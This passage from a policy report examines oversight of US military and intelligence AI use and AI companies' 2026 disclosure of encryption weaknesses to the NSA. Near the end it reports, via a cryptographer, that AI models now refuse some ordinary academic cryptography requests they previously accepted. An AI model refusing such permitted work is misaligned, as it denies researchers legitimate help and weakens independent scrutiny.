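| Congressional committees | Testimony and documents, by subpoena; Congress also controls budgets | A July 2026 hearing on the Fable order |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records, and documents from contractors | A 2020 audit of how the Pentagon protected AI data |
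| The Pentagon's testing office | Its approval of test plans, and a report before full production of a major weapon | A 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems |
| Directive 3000.09 | Review by senior officials before the Pentagon develops or fields certain autonomous weapons | OpenAI's contract, which relies on Pentagon policy for its limit on weapons |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Financial disclosure, and withdrawal from some decisions | Limits on technology executives who joined the Army Reserve in 2025 |

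At the hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no other department had reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that none had to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Kessler told another member that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for new models. The committee heard this testimony only after the order had ended. A committee's majority normally controls its subpoenas, so the Democrats who take over in January will have more power and more reason to demand the documents.

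The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2020 that the military offices and contractors it examined did not consistently protect their AI data, and some did not enforce strong passwords. An inspector general can only recommend changes, and the defence secretary may stop an inquiry into sensitive operations if he explains the decision to Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the officials.

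Congress created the testing office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that it duplicated other work. The government's case against a supplier's veto depends on the Pentagon being able to judge for itself whether a model is reliable. That is harder to believe with half as many independent testers. A chatbot that the Pentagon rents may also never be a large enough programme to require a report from the office.

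Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires three of the department's most senior officials to approve certain systems before development and again before use. But it exempts some supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles or drones, so the commander in the earlier example might need no special approval. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the need is urgent, and the secretary can rewrite the directive, although Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes. In November 2023, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any fully autonomous weapon was under review.

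Defence officials are subject to the same conflict-of-interest law that David Sacks needed waivers from. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including senior figures from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI. It said they would stay out of matters that could benefit their companies. They may bring useful expertise, but they also learn what the Army wants before most competitors do, and outsiders cannot see which matters the Army keeps them out of. Officials can also move into AI companies. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he retired as head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The rules for retired generals restrict lobbying but do not stop them from joining a company's board.

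### The encryption discoveries

The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 the agency urged the operators of sensitive government networks to replace their encryption faster, and revealed that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting systems in use. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that each company had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates and the names of the affected algorithms.

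There is a good case for withholding the details. Naming an algorithm tells attackers where to look, and replacing it everywhere takes years. Whichever algorithm is affected, most defenders also need to adopt the newer "post-quantum" standards that the discoveries do not affect. But a hospital with two technicians would like to know which of its systems to fix first. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe a week of seemingly mixed warnings that left even security experts unsure how bad the threat was.

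Very few people outside the companies and the government can check the decision. Soghoian (2026) found in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, had published one short statement without technical details. He understands that the experts who know more have promised secrecy and would lose access if they spoke. Congress's intelligence committees can demand a classified briefing, but few of their members could assess the mathematics. The best outside confirmation came from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which told The Record that the discovery was new and valid. That agency is a close ally of the NSA and was briefed by the US government, so it is a better judge of the mathematics than of how long to keep the details secret.

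The NSA has conflicting interests here, because a weakness that only it knows about helps it read foreign messages. In the 1970s it helped strengthen a public encryption standard against an attack that outsiders had not yet discovered, but it also favoured a shorter, weaker key. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that it had planted a back door in another standard, which the government withdrew the next year. This time the agency told people to stop using the weak algorithms, which counts in its favour.

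Anthropic and OpenAI have their own reasons to agree with the government. The Commerce Department had switched off Anthropic's best models six months earlier. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the NSA and chairs the task force that follows up on the companies' promises under the White House Accord. He reminded them of those promises in his statement on the discoveries. A company that wanted to publish more than the NSA liked would risk displeasing the official who judges its compliance.

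Officials may also have limited the research itself. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, cites a Financial Times report that the NSA asked developers to pause their work on breaking encryption and leave the rest to small teams that cooperate with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The request is hard to reconcile with the argument for racing China, since a foreign laboratory would not have to pause.

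Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Grubbs, a cryptographer, reports that the models already refuse some ordinary academic requests they would have accepted weeks earlier. He fears the NSA will face far less independent research. Academics found many of the flaws in earlier standards and are best placed to judge whether the secrecy is justified.

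To make their decision easier to check without helping attackers, the companies could deposit a dated record of their findings with an inspector general and promise to publish it once enough of the internet has changed its encryption. Both expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, but their joint statement gives no date for releasing the details.
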